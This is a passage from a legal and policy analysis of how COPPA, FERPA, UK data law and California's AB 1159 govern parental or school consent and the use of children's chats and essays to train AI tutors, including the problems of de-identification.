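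The case is harder if the provider fine-tunes a model for the tutor company alone, giving an existing model extra training on the tutor's conversations. The companies could argue that the provider is merely maintaining the tutor. The FTC could reply that the definition covers only activities *necessary* to maintain or analyse a service, and that building a better service goes beyond that. The commentary's sentence about AI does not resolve this, because it concerns disclosures to third parties and the dispute is over whether the provider is a third party.

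The tutor company might also remove names from the conversations before sending them for training. The Rule defines disclosure as the release of information "in identifiable form", so properly anonymous transcripts would need no separate consent. But chats are difficult to anonymize, since a child may mention her school, teacher and street while asking about homework.

The company that runs the home chatbot uses no outside provider. If it learned that the girl was 12, it would need her mother's consent to continue. It would not need separate consent to train on the girl's chats, because they never leave the company. In practice, it would probably close her account.

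Two companies could therefore train on the same conversation under different rules. A small company that rents its model must get separate consent from the parent before the model's owner can train on the data, while a large developer can include training in its general consent. The girl's privacy is at risk either way, arguably more so with the large developer, whose model may reach far more people. A rule for AI would be more coherent if it required separate consent for training, regardless of who does it.

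Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, notes that the FTC also did not explain whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments took effect, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the data is in a model. Morrison Foerster finds it unclear whether an operator needs a new separate consent each time it adds or changes a disclosure that is not integral. The Rule requires fresh consent for any material change in disclosure practices, so a first agreement to supply training data would surely qualify, but replacing one provider with another might not.

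### Consent as one option in UK law

A company in the UK may not have to ask the girl's mother, because it could rely on a lawful basis other than consent. If it trained a model on the basis of its legitimate interests, for example, it would have to let the girl object but would not need her mother's agreement. UK law also exempts online counselling services from the parental consent rule for under-13s, so a child can seek help without involving a parent.

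When a UK company does rely on consent, the person must agree freely, specifically, with enough information and by a clear action, which is close to the standard in the FTC's commentary. The larger difference is that COPPA gives the first decision to the parent, while UK law often leaves it to the company. The company must be ready to defend its reasoning to the ICO, which can reject it years later, as the Reddit and MediaLab fines show. Parents receive fewer requests under this approach, but it offers less protection against a company that expects nobody to check.

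### What parents do when companies ask, or don't

The best-known evidence about COPPA comes from parents whose consent Facebook never sought. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 US parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook barred children under 13, but according to their parents, 19% of the 10-year-olds, 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds had accounts. Of the parents who knew their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped create the account.

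Among the parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% knew it had a minimum age. But 35% of parents who knew about the minimum age thought it was only a recommendation. When boyd and colleagues asked why such limits existed, parents tended to mention maturity, adult content or dangerous strangers, and only two mentioned privacy. Some 78% of parents could imagine letting their child join a service below its minimum age, most often for schoolwork.

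The researchers concluded that COPPA had undermined parents' choices by giving companies a reason to exclude children instead of seeking consent. By going along with a false birth date, the parents had in effect consented, but they had also deprived their children of COPPA's protection. The survey relied on parents' own accounts and on a panel of people who had opted in to such research. It also cannot show how parents would have responded to a proper request for consent, since Facebook made none. Its findings still fit the home chatbot closely, because the age limit is the same and homework is the use for which parents were most willing to break a limit.

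Evidence on how many parents complete verification is much thinner. During the FTC's review of the Rule, one safe harbor program reported that parents who are offered the card method use it up to 11% of the time when they know that the company will refund the charge. Some of the other parents may have chosen a different method, so this is not a completion rate for parental consent as a whole. The 11% is also the top of a range, and the program opposed the change under discussion. Even so, the figure suggests that most parents avoid using a payment card when a children's app asks for one. The FTC replied that it expected more parents to use cards once companies no longer had to charge them, but it gave no data to support this.

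Parents who do complete the process may not know what they have agreed to. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8 to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the same privacy policy in one of six designs and took a six-question quiz on it. Most could then decide whether to consent. The researchers counted five correct answers as adequate understanding.

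Only 17.4% of the parents who saw the policy as plain text reached that mark, although 81.5% of them said afterwards that they understood the terms. The median parent in this group spent 10 seconds on the policy. In the three designs that let parents consent regardless of their score, 107 of the 110 who failed the quiz consented. Parents who passed consented at about the same rate (31 of 32).

Better design helped somewhat. Of the parents who saw a short series of illustrated slides after the policy, 41.7% passed at the first attempt. They did better than the plain-text group, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In three of Ma and colleagues' designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and try again, and could not consent if they failed twice. By the end, 67 of the 151 parents in those groups (44%) had passed. But 43.6% of those who used the most demanding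 design called the time it took a burden, compared with 17.4% of those who saw plain text.

The experiment did not test whether the person consenting was a parent, and its participants were paid volunteers who chose in an imaginary situation. They might be more careful with a real app and their own child's data. More importantly for AI training, each parent made a single decision about the whole policy. The study therefore cannot show how many would agree to a separate request to use the data for training if they could refuse and still use the app.

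### The case against parental consent, and the reply

The results support an old complaint that consent shifts responsibility from the company to a person with little time and even less information. Several industry commenters told the FTC that a second request would only add to "consent fatigue", the tendency to approve requests without reading them because there are so many. Some called it redundant, and some warned that it would obstruct useful disclosures, such as those for independent research. The FTC responded by letting companies combine the two requests in one process, so the mother can make both choices at once. That reduces her work, but it also makes her more likely to approve the second request without reading it.

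Verification burdens both parents and companies. A parent may have to supply a payment card, an identity document or a picture of her face to protect a child's privacy, and repeat this for every app. Companies have to pay for verification, and FTC staff estimate that at least 94% of the roughly 6,140 operators subject to the Rule are small businesses. For a service that is not aimed at children, excluding them is cheaper than verifying parental consent.

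Some commenters suggested that an app store or device maker should verify the parent once and pass requests on to her. A group of state attorneys general thought this might reduce how often parents must hand over sensitive data, and the FTC has agreed in general terms that platforms could have an important role. This would make it easier to prove who is consenting, but it would not increase the 10 seconds that parents spend on the policy, and faster approval might reduce that time.

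Another objection is that children need some privacy from their parents. Around 2000, a mother who reviewed the data a games site held on her daughter might have found an address and a list of hobbies. A mother who reviews a chatbot's data could read her daughter's questions about her own body, her friends or her mother. A child who knows this may stop asking or move to a service where she can lie about her age.

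The objection is stronger for teenagers. COPPA stops requiring parental consent at age 13, but some legislators want to give parents more control over older children's use of AI. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticises a Senate bill on teenagers' access to AI as a "one-size-fits-all mandate". Families differ in how much supervision a 16-year-old needs, and some teenagers turn to a chatbot because they cannot talk to a parent.

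Defenders of parental consent can point out that parents want the responsibility. In the 2011 survey, 93% thought they should have the final say over which online services their child uses. The law has also had some effect. A Center for Media Education study cited by boyd and colleagues, made a year after COPPA came in, found a significant decline in the data websites collected about children. Someone has to decide for a seven-year-old, and a parent has fewer conflicts of interest than a company that profits from the data.

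The best argument for a separate consent is that it protects children's data even if parents never read the request, because the company needs their agreement and ignoring the request counts as refusing. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the amendments, made a similar point in the FTC's announcement, stressing that companies could not share and monetise children's data "without active permission". With an opt-out, by contrast, the data flows until the parent finds the setting.

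This protection covers only the uses that an operator must ask about separately. A parent who wants her daughter to have the tutor must still agree to the main request, and the operator can include training its own models in that request.

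## When a school consents in place of parents

The district licensed the homework tutor without anyone asking the girl's mother for consent, and the law may not have required it. FERPA's school official exception lets the district share the girl's records with the tutor company. An FTC policy known as school authorization lets the district approve what the company collects from the girl herself. The company needs both of these permissions, which come from different agencies and have different conditions.

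### The school official exception

In testimony to a House committee in December 2025, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union counted 16 exceptions to FERPA's consent rule and called them narrow. The exception for school officials originally let teachers and other staff see the files they needed. The Education Department extended it to outside contractors by regulation, then issued guidance interpreting it to include online services, which neither the statute nor the regulations mention. The regulation, 34 CFR 99.31(a)(1), sets four conditions for an outside company.

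The company must do work that the school would otherwise have its own employees do. Homework help easily meets this requirement, since teachers and classroom aides already provide it. It is harder to argue that the district would have hired someone to chat with the girl about her weekend or to develop the company's next product.

The school must also determine that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records. The department asks whether a staff member needs the record to do the job. By that standard, the tutor needs the girl's name, grade and math class, and perhaps her recent marks. It does not need her disciplinary history, and the district must use reasonable methods to prevent the company from accessing it.

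Parents learn little about these decisions. The district must publish its criteria for who counts as a school official once a year, but it does not have to list the companies that met them. Schools must log most outside requests for a child's records, but the Congressional Research Service reads the law as exempting disclosures to school officials. The mother therefore cannot rely on the log to learn that the tutor company has her daughter's data.

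The strictest-sounding condition is that the company must be under the school's "direct control" in how it uses and maintains the records. In practice, the department accepts a contract, and in some cases the vendor's own terms of service, as establishing control. A district that negotiates a contract can at least strike out a clause, but one that just clicks "agree" controls little beyond whether to keep using the product. The tutor's contract allows use "to improve the service", and a district that doesn't know what those words cover would struggle to show that it controls the use.

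Finally, the company may use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and it may not pass them on without consent unless an exception applies. The tutor company passes data to the model provider whenever the girl asks a question. The regulations permit this if the company is acting on the school's behalf and the provider also qualifies under an exception. If the provider also relies on the school official exception, the district must have direct control over it, even though the two have no contract. The tutor company could try to solve this by writing the district's terms into its own contract with the provider, but somebody would still have to check that the provider followed them.

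A careful district could probably make the tutor fit the exception. In the example, the tutoring meets the first two conditions, but the vague contract and the model provider's position leave the other two in doubt. The district would risk little by getting this wrong, since the department never cut off a school's funding over FERPA in the law's first 50 years.

### Whether chats and AI feedback are education records

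The exception matters only if the data is an education record. The class lists the district sent to the company clearly qualify. A conversation stored under the girl's name relates directly to her, so its status depends on whether the school, or someone acting for it, "maintains" it.

The Supreme Court considered the word "maintained" in FERPA's definition of education records in *Owasso v. Falvo*, a 2002 case on peer grading. The Court held that the grades students gave each other were not education records, at least until the teacher entered them in the gradebook. The justices gave the examples of records kept in a filing cabinet or "on a permanent secure database", and they reasoned that a child holding a classmate's quiz does not keep records as a registrar does. The Court did not decide whether FERPA protects the grades on assignments after pupils hand in the work.

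Some lower courts have since read the definition narrowly. In *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a federal court in California held that emails about a pupil were education records only if the office had placed them in his file. A tutor company could argue that chats are as fleeting as emails. The Education Department reads the definition much more broadly. In a March 2025 letter to states and districts, it wrote that everything a school maintains about a student is an education record, apart from the statute's exceptions, whether or not the school counts it as part of the "official" file. The letter was aimed at schools that withheld pupils' "gender plans" from parents, but its reasoning applies equally to chat logs.

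No court appears to have decided how FERPA applies to an AI tutor. The most likely answers are these:

| Data | Education record? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A question on its way to the model | Probably not | Nobody has stored it yet |
| A saved chat under the girl's account | Probably | A company acting for the school keeps it in a database |
| A stored note that she "finds fractions hard" | Probably | The company keeps it and uses it in later lessons |
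| Feedback that appears once and is not saved | Probably not | It resembles the quiz in a classmate's hands |
| An AI-suggested grade that the teacher enters in the gradebook | Almost certainly | The department and several courts treat recorded grades as education records |
| The model provider's short-term log for detecting abuse | Unclear | The provider may be keeping it for its own purposes |

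FERPA exempts a teacher's private notes if nobody except a substitute can see them. An AI tutor's notes about a student would probably not qualify, even if the student's teacher were the only person at school who could open them, because the company that provides the tutor also holds them.

If the tutor tells the teacher that the girl "may have a reading difficulty" and the school keeps that statement, her mother can see it within 45 days of asking, challenge it as inaccurate and demand a hearing. If the statement is not an education record, FERPA gives her no right to see it and does not stop the company from passing it on.

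For a company's records to count as a school's education records, the company must also be "acting for" the school. The tutor company clearly is, because it has a contract with the district. But if a teacher signs her class up for a free chatbot on her own initiative, the chatbot's maker can argue that it acts only for itself, and FERPA may then not cover the pupils' chats.

### School authorization and the Edmodo case

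Neither COPPA nor the COPPA Rule gives schools the power to consent for parents. But in the commentary it published with the original Rule in 1999, the FTC accepted that a school could act as the parents' agent, and it has since set out the conditions in guidance.

The company may use the data only for the school's educational purposes. It must give the school the same notice and rights over the data that it would otherwise give parents. The FTC also recommends that the school or district decide whether to consent, rather than individual teachers.

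In May 2023, the FTC brought a case against Edmodo, a company that had treated a school's consent as a formality. Teachers used Edmodo's platform to set up virtual classrooms, share materials and hold discussions. Edmodo collected pupils' names, email addresses, dates of birth and device identifiers, and used children's data to show advertising. It did not ask parents for consent. Its terms of service made schools and teachers "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA and told them to obtain consent from every parent. According to the FTC, Edmodo did not give teachers the information they needed to do this.

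The FTC objected to the advertising because a school can authorize only educational uses, so even a fully informed school could not have approved it. The FTC also charged that shifting the COPPA duties onto schools was itself an unfair practice under the FTC Act, the general consumer protection law it enforces. This was the FTC's first unfairness claim about a company's dealings with schools. COPPA places those duties on the operator, and a teacher who wants to post homework is poorly placed to handle a company's legal compliance.

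Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. Edmodo had already closed its US service in 2022, during the investigation. The order bars the company from using schools as intermediaries to obtain parents' consent and from using children's data for advertising. It also requires Edmodo to delete models built with unlawfully collected data.

A contract clause making the district responsible for complying with COPPA would therefore not protect the tutor company. The company must tell the district what it collects, who receives it and why, including what the model provider does with the girl's chats. If the company leaves out the provider, the district has not given informed consent to the provider's involvement.

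### The rules that both agencies have put off

Schools' authority to consent in place of parents is still based on FTC guidance. In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding it to the COPPA Rule. The proposal would have let a school consent for a "school-authorized education purpose" under a written agreement with the company. The agreement had to identify the person giving consent, limit the company's use of the data and keep the data under the school's direct control, a condition taken from FERPA. In January 2025 the FTC adopted most of its other proposed amendments but left out the ones on school authorization. It said the Education Department was planning to amend the FERPA regulations, and it wanted to avoid conflicts between the two sets of rules. In the meantime, the FTC said, it would continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

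The Education Department has repeatedly missed its target dates for proposing new FERPA rules. *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025), from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, gave the target as January 2026. The department's next agenda moved it to September 2026, according to Mitropoulos and Richard's *Higher Ed Rules to Watch* (2026). In late August, The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) reported that the department still intended to issue new FERPA rules that year. The department does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

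It is unclear whether the department will use negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency bargains with affected groups before it proposes a rule. Negotiation would delay a proposal further. Mitropoulos and Richard, lawyers at Nixon Peabody, describe the plan as negotiated rulemaking, but NAICU's *Administration Unveils Plans for Multiple Rulemakings, Civil Rights Overhaul*, a summary from the association of private nonprofit colleges, lists five negotiated rulemakings planned for 2026, and FERPA is not among them.

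According to Mitropoulos and Richard, the planned revisions address the definition of education records, disclosures to outside vendors, responses to law enforcement, complaints, and enforcement. They also think the department may try to let parents sue schools. That would be difficult to do by regulation, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue under FERPA, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that an agency cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not create.

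The Bruman Group, a law firm that advises education agencies, expects the department to broaden its definition of education records to include all information that relates to a student and that a school maintains. The department's main concern is again gender identity, but a definition that broad would also remove most of the doubt about whether saved chats with an AI tutor are education records, even if the department never considered chatbots.

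For now, schools have only the department's advice. In its annual privacy letter of August 2026, the department expressed concern about student data going to outside services and reminded schools that FERPA's limits on redisclosure apply to that data. It separately issued non-binding guidance on classroom technology. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) lists the five questions the department suggests schools ask about a tool, none of which is about the data it collects: what learning problem the tool solves, when to use it, who should use it, for how long, and what evidence shows that it works.

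States can set stricter rules, but these may not help this pupil. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* that the state's Public Education Department has proposed a student privacy rule that would allow some AI training. The rule would not apply to existing vendor contracts, so if the girl lived there, the district's current contract with the tutor company would stay as it is.

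### Tools that teachers adopt on their own

Both routes to consent assume that a school has reviewed the product and made a decision. But often a teacher finds a free tool and asks the class to sign up. Information security specialists call this "shadow IT", technology that people use at work without their organisation's approval.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed current and former US educators in October and November 2024 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Discarding 75 poor-quality responses left 375, with 251 from schools and 124 from colleges. Each participant named three to five tools that they had chosen themselves and that their institution had not provided.

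The participants listed 494 different tools in 1,373 entries. Among the school educators, 31 named ChatGPT, despite its minimum age. Pupils as well as teachers used most of these tools. The school educators reported 338 apps that required pupils to register with their school credentials, so the makers could connect a pupil's activity to a named account.

Only 24 of the 375 educators mentioned privacy or security when they explained their choice of tools, but when the researchers asked directly, 176 said they had considered it for at least one tool. Some 62 kept using an app they did not trust, often because they depended on it or knew of no alternative.

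School rules had limited influence. Only 80 of the 251 school educators (32%) knew of any policy on unapproved tools. Across schools and colleges, 22 participants admitted breaking a policy they knew about, and one of them complained that the institution offered no workable way to use new technology. Of the 107 participants warned about unapproved tools, 33 changed what they did. Supervisors sometimes encouraged educators to use these tools, and 141 participants had found one through an administrator or supervisor. Kelso and colleagues also surveyed 21 administrators, only two of whom worked in schools. Seven of the 21 had recommended such tools.

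These figures do not show how common unapproved tools are, because the survey included only people who had used them. The number of entries is also large partly because participants were asked to name at least three. Some answers are doubtful. School educators most often named Google Classroom, which many districts provide officially. Three participants named Edmodo, which had closed two years earlier, and only one of them said they had stopped using it. The survey is still good evidence of how teachers choose tools and of how little a policy achieves when most teachers have never heard of it.

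The researchers also read the privacy policies and terms of 14 of the most popular apps. Eight claimed to comply with FERPA, and one apparently did not comply. The other five (Quizlet, Khan Academy, Quizizz, Seesaw and Padlet) claimed to comply only when an institution had bought a licence. A pupil could therefore use the same product in two classrooms and have FERPA protection in only one, depending on whether the district or the teacher had set it up.

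A teacher's click is also weak evidence of the school's consent. Under FERPA, the school has to determine that the company has a legitimate educational interest, and the company has to be under the school's control. Under COPPA, a company that relies on a teacher needs some reason to believe that she can consent for the school. Both laws' requirements are hard to meet if the district has never heard of the product. But official approval doesn't guarantee privacy either. Kelso and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 96% of school-approved apps send data to advertisers.

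### Parents' lawsuits and the schools' reply

Because families cannot sue under FERPA or COPPA, parents who object to school consent have turned to state privacy laws and wiretapping laws. They mainly argue that a school can decide what to teach but has no authority to give a child's data to a company. They add that consent is hardly voluntary when attendance is compulsory and the whole class uses the product.

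In 2024 parents sued IXL Learning, whose practice exercises many schools assign, for collecting and using their children's data without parental consent. IXL replied that the school districts had accepted its terms of service on the families' behalf and that those terms required private arbitration of disputes. The FTC filed a brief arguing that COPPA does not bind parents in this way, and the federal judge refused to order arbitration. In 2025 another federal judge in California allowed parts of a similar suit against PowerSchool, which sells student record systems, to go ahead.

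An earlier ruling favoured the companies. New Mexico's attorney general sued Google over its school software, alleging that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2020 a federal judge dismissed the COPPA claim, accepting that Google could obtain consent through schools, as the FTC's guidance allowed. The decisions are compatible because a school's agreement may satisfy COPPA without waiving a family's right to go to court or its claims under state law.

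Parents may have a stronger case against schools than they did a few years ago. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that parents were likely to succeed in their constitutional challenge to California policies that stopped schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. The Court relied partly on parents' right to direct their children's upbringing and education. Lawyers could argue that the same right entitles parents to know which companies hold their child's conversations. But a case about a homework tutor would involve very different facts, and the US Constitution restricts public schools, not the companies that supply them.

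Schools argue that asking every parent about every product would be unworkable. Instructure, an education software company, found that districts used an average of 2,739 digital tools each in the 2023–24 school year. Even a school with 500 pupils and only 30 tools would need 15,000 decisions from parents. School and industry groups told the FTC that teachers would also have to prepare separate lessons for children whose parents refused or didn't answer.

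The experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some support to letting schools consent in place of parents, since nearly all the parents who had not understood the privacy policy consented anyway when the design let them. A district has lawyers and technical staff who can read a contract, and it can demand changes that no single parent could obtain. But this helps only if the district uses that power, and a district short of money has reason to accept a free product without asking many questions.

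The choice can vary by tool. Ellerson Ng reports that the Education Department now tells schools to get each parent's written consent, rather than rely on an opt-out, for surveys on eight sensitive subjects, including political beliefs, sexual behaviour and family income. Districts could divide AI products in a similar way. They could approve a fractions tutor for everyone and publish what it does with the data, but ask each parent before giving pupils a chatbot that talks to them about their mood or home life.

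## Purpose limits when data can train a model

Suppose the girl asks the homework tutor to check her paragraphs in an essay about her summer. She writes that her brother broke his leg when a float collapsed at the town's Fourth of July parade. The district licensed the tutor to help with homework, so the company may clearly use the essay to answer her. The company might also want to use the essay to build a better tutor, and the contract's phrase "to improve the service" may allow that.

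Privacy law handles such cases through purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Lawmakers were worried about companies selling pupils' details or advertising to them, which are clearly not teaching. AI training is harder to classify because it can look like either routine maintenance of the tutor or work on a new product.

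### How each law ties data to a purpose

FERPA's reuse rule, 34 CFR 99.33, lets a company that receives information from education records use it only "for the purposes for which the disclosure was made". The rule covers information that the school discloses, but the girl typed the essay herself. That gap matters little if the saved essay is an education record, because the school official exception puts the company's use of such records under the district's control. The bigger weakness is that the district can describe the purpose as broadly as it likes. The Education Department's 2015 model contract terms recommend a clause that lets the provider use data for "improving services under this Agreement".

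COPPA has no general rule limiting data to the purpose it was collected for. It bans a company from requiring more data than an activity needs, but that ban doesn't limit what the company does with the data afterwards. The tutor needs the essay to check it, so collecting the essay complies with the ban, whatever the company does with it later. Whether later uses are allowed depends mainly on what the company told the parent or school in its notice.

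COPPA is stricter about the device numbers and cookies that a company collects without consent for "internal operations". The company may not use them "for any other purpose", and the Rule's list of these operations does not include improving the service.

When a school consents in a parent's place, the FTC allows only educational uses of the child's data. The FTC proposed counting "improving" the service as an educational use if the improvement was directly related to the service the school had approved, but it left this school authorization proposal out of the 2025 amendments. As a result, it has not settled whether a school can approve using the data to train a model.

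The UK GDPR comes closest to a true purpose rule. A company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the test for compatibility into a new Article 8A, in force since February 2026. The company must consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
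- how sensitive the data is;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption.

The Act also lists uses that automatically count as compatible. One is scientific research, which the Act defines to include commercial research and "technological development" that can reasonably be described as scientific. An AI company could argue that training qualifies, although it would have to meet the Act's safeguards for research. The argument would not help a company that collected the data based on consent, since it will usually need new consent for a new purpose.

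A company can avoid the compatibility test by naming training as a purpose from the start, but it still needs a lawful basis for the training and must describe it specifically. In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO took the view that developing a general model and developing an application based on it are different purposes, so a vague reference to "improving our services" is unlikely to cover both.

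The Children's Code adds a detrimental use standard, under which companies should not use children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing" or against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. This does little to restrict ordinary training, because nobody has shown that training a model on a child's essay harms the child. The standard would matter more if a company trained a chatbot on children's conversations to keep them talking longer, since the Code discusses features that extend use under this standard. The Code's data minimisation standard is more relevant to ordinary training. It limits collection to what a company needs for the parts of a service in which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged", and a child who uses a service to check her essay is not knowingly engaged in building a model.

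### Four uses of one essay

The tutor company could use the essay to answer the girl, fix a fault in the tutor or fine-tune the tutor. The model provider could use it to train a general model that it sells to everyone. The table covers the case where the saved essay is an education record, it still identifies her, and the British company did not list training among its original purposes.

| Use | FERPA | COPPA | UK GDPR |
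|---|---|---|---|
| Checking her paragraphs | Allowed | Allowed once a parent or the school consents | Allowed |
| Fixing a fault that garbled her essay | Allowed | Allowed under the same consent | Almost certainly compatible |
| Fine-tuning the tutor | Depends on the contract | A parent's general consent covers it if the notice disclosed it; a school's power to approve it is unsettled | Depends on the context and safeguards; needs new consent if the company relied on consent |
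| Training the provider's general model | Needs a parent's written consent | Needs a parent's separate consent; a school probably cannot approve it | Probably incompatible without consent |

All three laws allow the first two uses and restrict the last. They differ most over fine-tuning, where permission depends on whether improving a product counts as part of providing it.

Companies can reasonably argue that it is. Software makers have long studied how people use their products, and a tutor that repeats its mistakes serves pupils badly. If many seventh-graders misunderstand its explanation of topic sentences, the district would presumably want the company to improve that explanation, and the girl might benefit next term.

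The argument against this is that the company can deliver the service without improving it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, reasoned in 2019 that improving a service is not usually necessary to perform the contract with its users. Its view does not bind UK regulators, but the same reasoning applies to any law that limits data use to what is "necessary". The company also keeps the improvement after the girl leaves the school and the contract ends.

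A more practical test is whether the company needs this particular essay. It has to read the girl's paragraphs to check them, and it may need the same text to reproduce the fault that garbled them. Fine-tuning is a separate purpose under this test, because several thousand other essays at her level would work as well, and the company could pay pupils or teachers to write them. But adults imitating 12-year-olds probably make different mistakes from real 12-year-olds, and a tutor trained only on paid volunteers' essays might do worse for pupils with dyslexia or those still learning English.

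### California's law and its product improvement clause

California tried to settle some of these questions with its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) of 2014, now called KOPIPA. Unlike FERPA, the law binds education technology companies directly. It bars them from selling students' information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles of students for purposes other than schooling. Dozens of states have followed California's example, according to *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026), an announcement by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the advocacy group that sponsored the law's latest revision.

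The 2014 law had two large loopholes. First, it covered only products that were used "primarily" for school purposes and were designed and marketed for them. The Markup's *California tried to protect students' data. Tech companies found loopholes* (2026) gives the example of Duolingo, which has a version for schools but is also popular with adults. Second, a clause lets a company use information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own product.

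Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revision, AB 1159, on September 10, 2026. Its provisions for schools take effect on January 1, 2027, and a new chapter for colleges follows in July. The final text, reproduced in *AB 1159* (2026) by the legislative tracking site GovBuddy, drops the word "primarily" and covers products either designed or marketed for schools. It also bars companies from using pupils' identifiable information to train generative AI or develop any other AI system. Unlike COPPA, it has no exception for parental consent.

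But the Legislature kept the product improvement clause, which states that the list of prohibitions "does not prohibit" those uses, and that list now includes the ban on training. Read literally, the clause would let the tutor company fine-tune its tutor on the girl's essay, because fine-tuning improves the product.

A court would probably reject that reading because it would limit the ban to training for products other than the company's own, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a new provision with little effect. The bill's history also points towards a broad ban. An earlier version, summarised by the legislative tracker Plural Policy, allowed training that furthered school purposes and benefited the school, but the final text omits that exception. In January 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159 (Addis)* (2026) described an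 amendment meant to clarify that companies and their vendors could train generative AI only on de-identified data. Still, the Legislature could have removed the doubt by adding a few words to the old clause, but it did not.

The ban might even restrict repairs. California law defines training a generative system to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" by its developer. If the tutor garbles the girl's essay and an engineer runs it through a corrected model to check the fix, that looks like testing. The old clause helps here because it expressly protects "diagnosing" a product. The law separately protects adaptive learning, so the tutor can still use what it has stored about the girl to choose her next exercise.

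The new law will let families sue only if the pupil has suffered actual damages, and they must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A pupil whose essay was used to train a model may find it hard to prove any loss. The law also exempts general-audience products that are not designed or marketed for schools, so it would not protect what the girl types into her home chatbot, even if she uses it for homework.

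### Whether companies can de-identify a chat

Most of these limits apply only to information that identifies someone. Under FERPA's de-identification rule, 34 CFR 99.31(b), a school or company may release records without consent once it has removed all personally identifiable information. It must also reasonably determine that a "reasonable person in the school community" with no personal knowledge of the events could not identify the pupil, taking into account other releases and other reasonably available information. In 2014 the Education Department advised that vendors could use data stripped of direct and indirect identifiers for other purposes, unless their contracts said otherwise.

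The rule therefore lets the company train on the essay once it no longer identifies the girl. In *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, a policy memo to the Education Department, Langevine (2026) calls this a key gap because students would not expect the reuse and cannot audit it. UK law similarly does not apply to anonymous information, but it does apply if the company has only replaced names with codes that somebody could reverse.

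AB 1159 sets a higher standard: nobody should reasonably be able to link the information to a particular individual, household or school. The January version of the bill required reasonable safeguards, a public promise not to re-identify anyone, and contracts binding recipients to the same terms. The signed law also requires measures consistent with FERPA and with any policy the district has. The company must let the district review its process before using the data, and may not use the data if the district finds the process inadequate. But the law does not require the district to conduct a review, and most districts have few people who could judge such a process.

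The company can delete the name column from a spreadsheet of test scores, but identifying details can appear anywhere in an essay. Software could remove the names of the girl, her brother and her town, but the broken leg and the collapsed float would remain. Anyone in the school community who had read about the accident in the local paper could work out who wrote the essay unless the company removed the story as well.

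Several well-known cases and experiments show how difficult this is:

- In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from what she had searched for.
- In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Commercial software for anonymising text did not reliably prevent this.
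- In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous writing to other profiles of the same people. In their best result they found 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none.

These results do not transfer directly to a homework tutor. The people in all three had left long trails of searches or posts, while a 12-year-old may have written little in public to compare with her essay. Inferring someone's sex or city also reveals much less than finding their name. But a company that keeps a pupil's chats together for a school year creates a similar trail, and classmates and teachers already know many of the facts an outsider would have to search for. The 2026 study also suggests that text that is safe today may not remain so, because the tools for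 matching it keep improving.

The tutor company can reduce the risk by splitting up each pupil's conversations and discarding those that tell personal stories. It could also train with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can affect the model much, but this reduces the model's quality. VaultGemma, a small model that Google trained this way and released in September 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models of its size from five years earlier. The company can probably de-identify short answers to fractions questions safely, but any claim that it has de-identified essays or conversations about a pupil's life deserves suspicion.

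### Laws and bills that restrict training on minors' data

Some legislators want to ban training on children's data instead of limiting it by purpose. Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (S. 4199) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It went to the Commerce Committee and is not law. The bill would bar a company that offers an AI chatbot from using the personal data of anyone under 18 "for the purpose of training a covered algorithm", or from passing it to someone else for training. Covered algorithms include any machine learning system. Parents could not consent to an exception.

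The bill would apply if a company actually knew that a user was a minor or if the circumstances fairly implied it, which is broader than COPPA's actual knowledge standard. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, OpenAI puts users into ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, if its software estimates that they are under 18. A company that had made such an estimate would struggle to argue that it had no idea the user was a minor.

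The main exception lets companies use minors' data to test for risks of harm and to address the risks they find. The exception makes sense because a company may need real conversations to teach a chatbot how to respond to a suicidal teenager. But those conversations also need the most protection, and a company could describe a lot of training as addressing a risk. The bill doesn't require the company to show that invented examples would not work.

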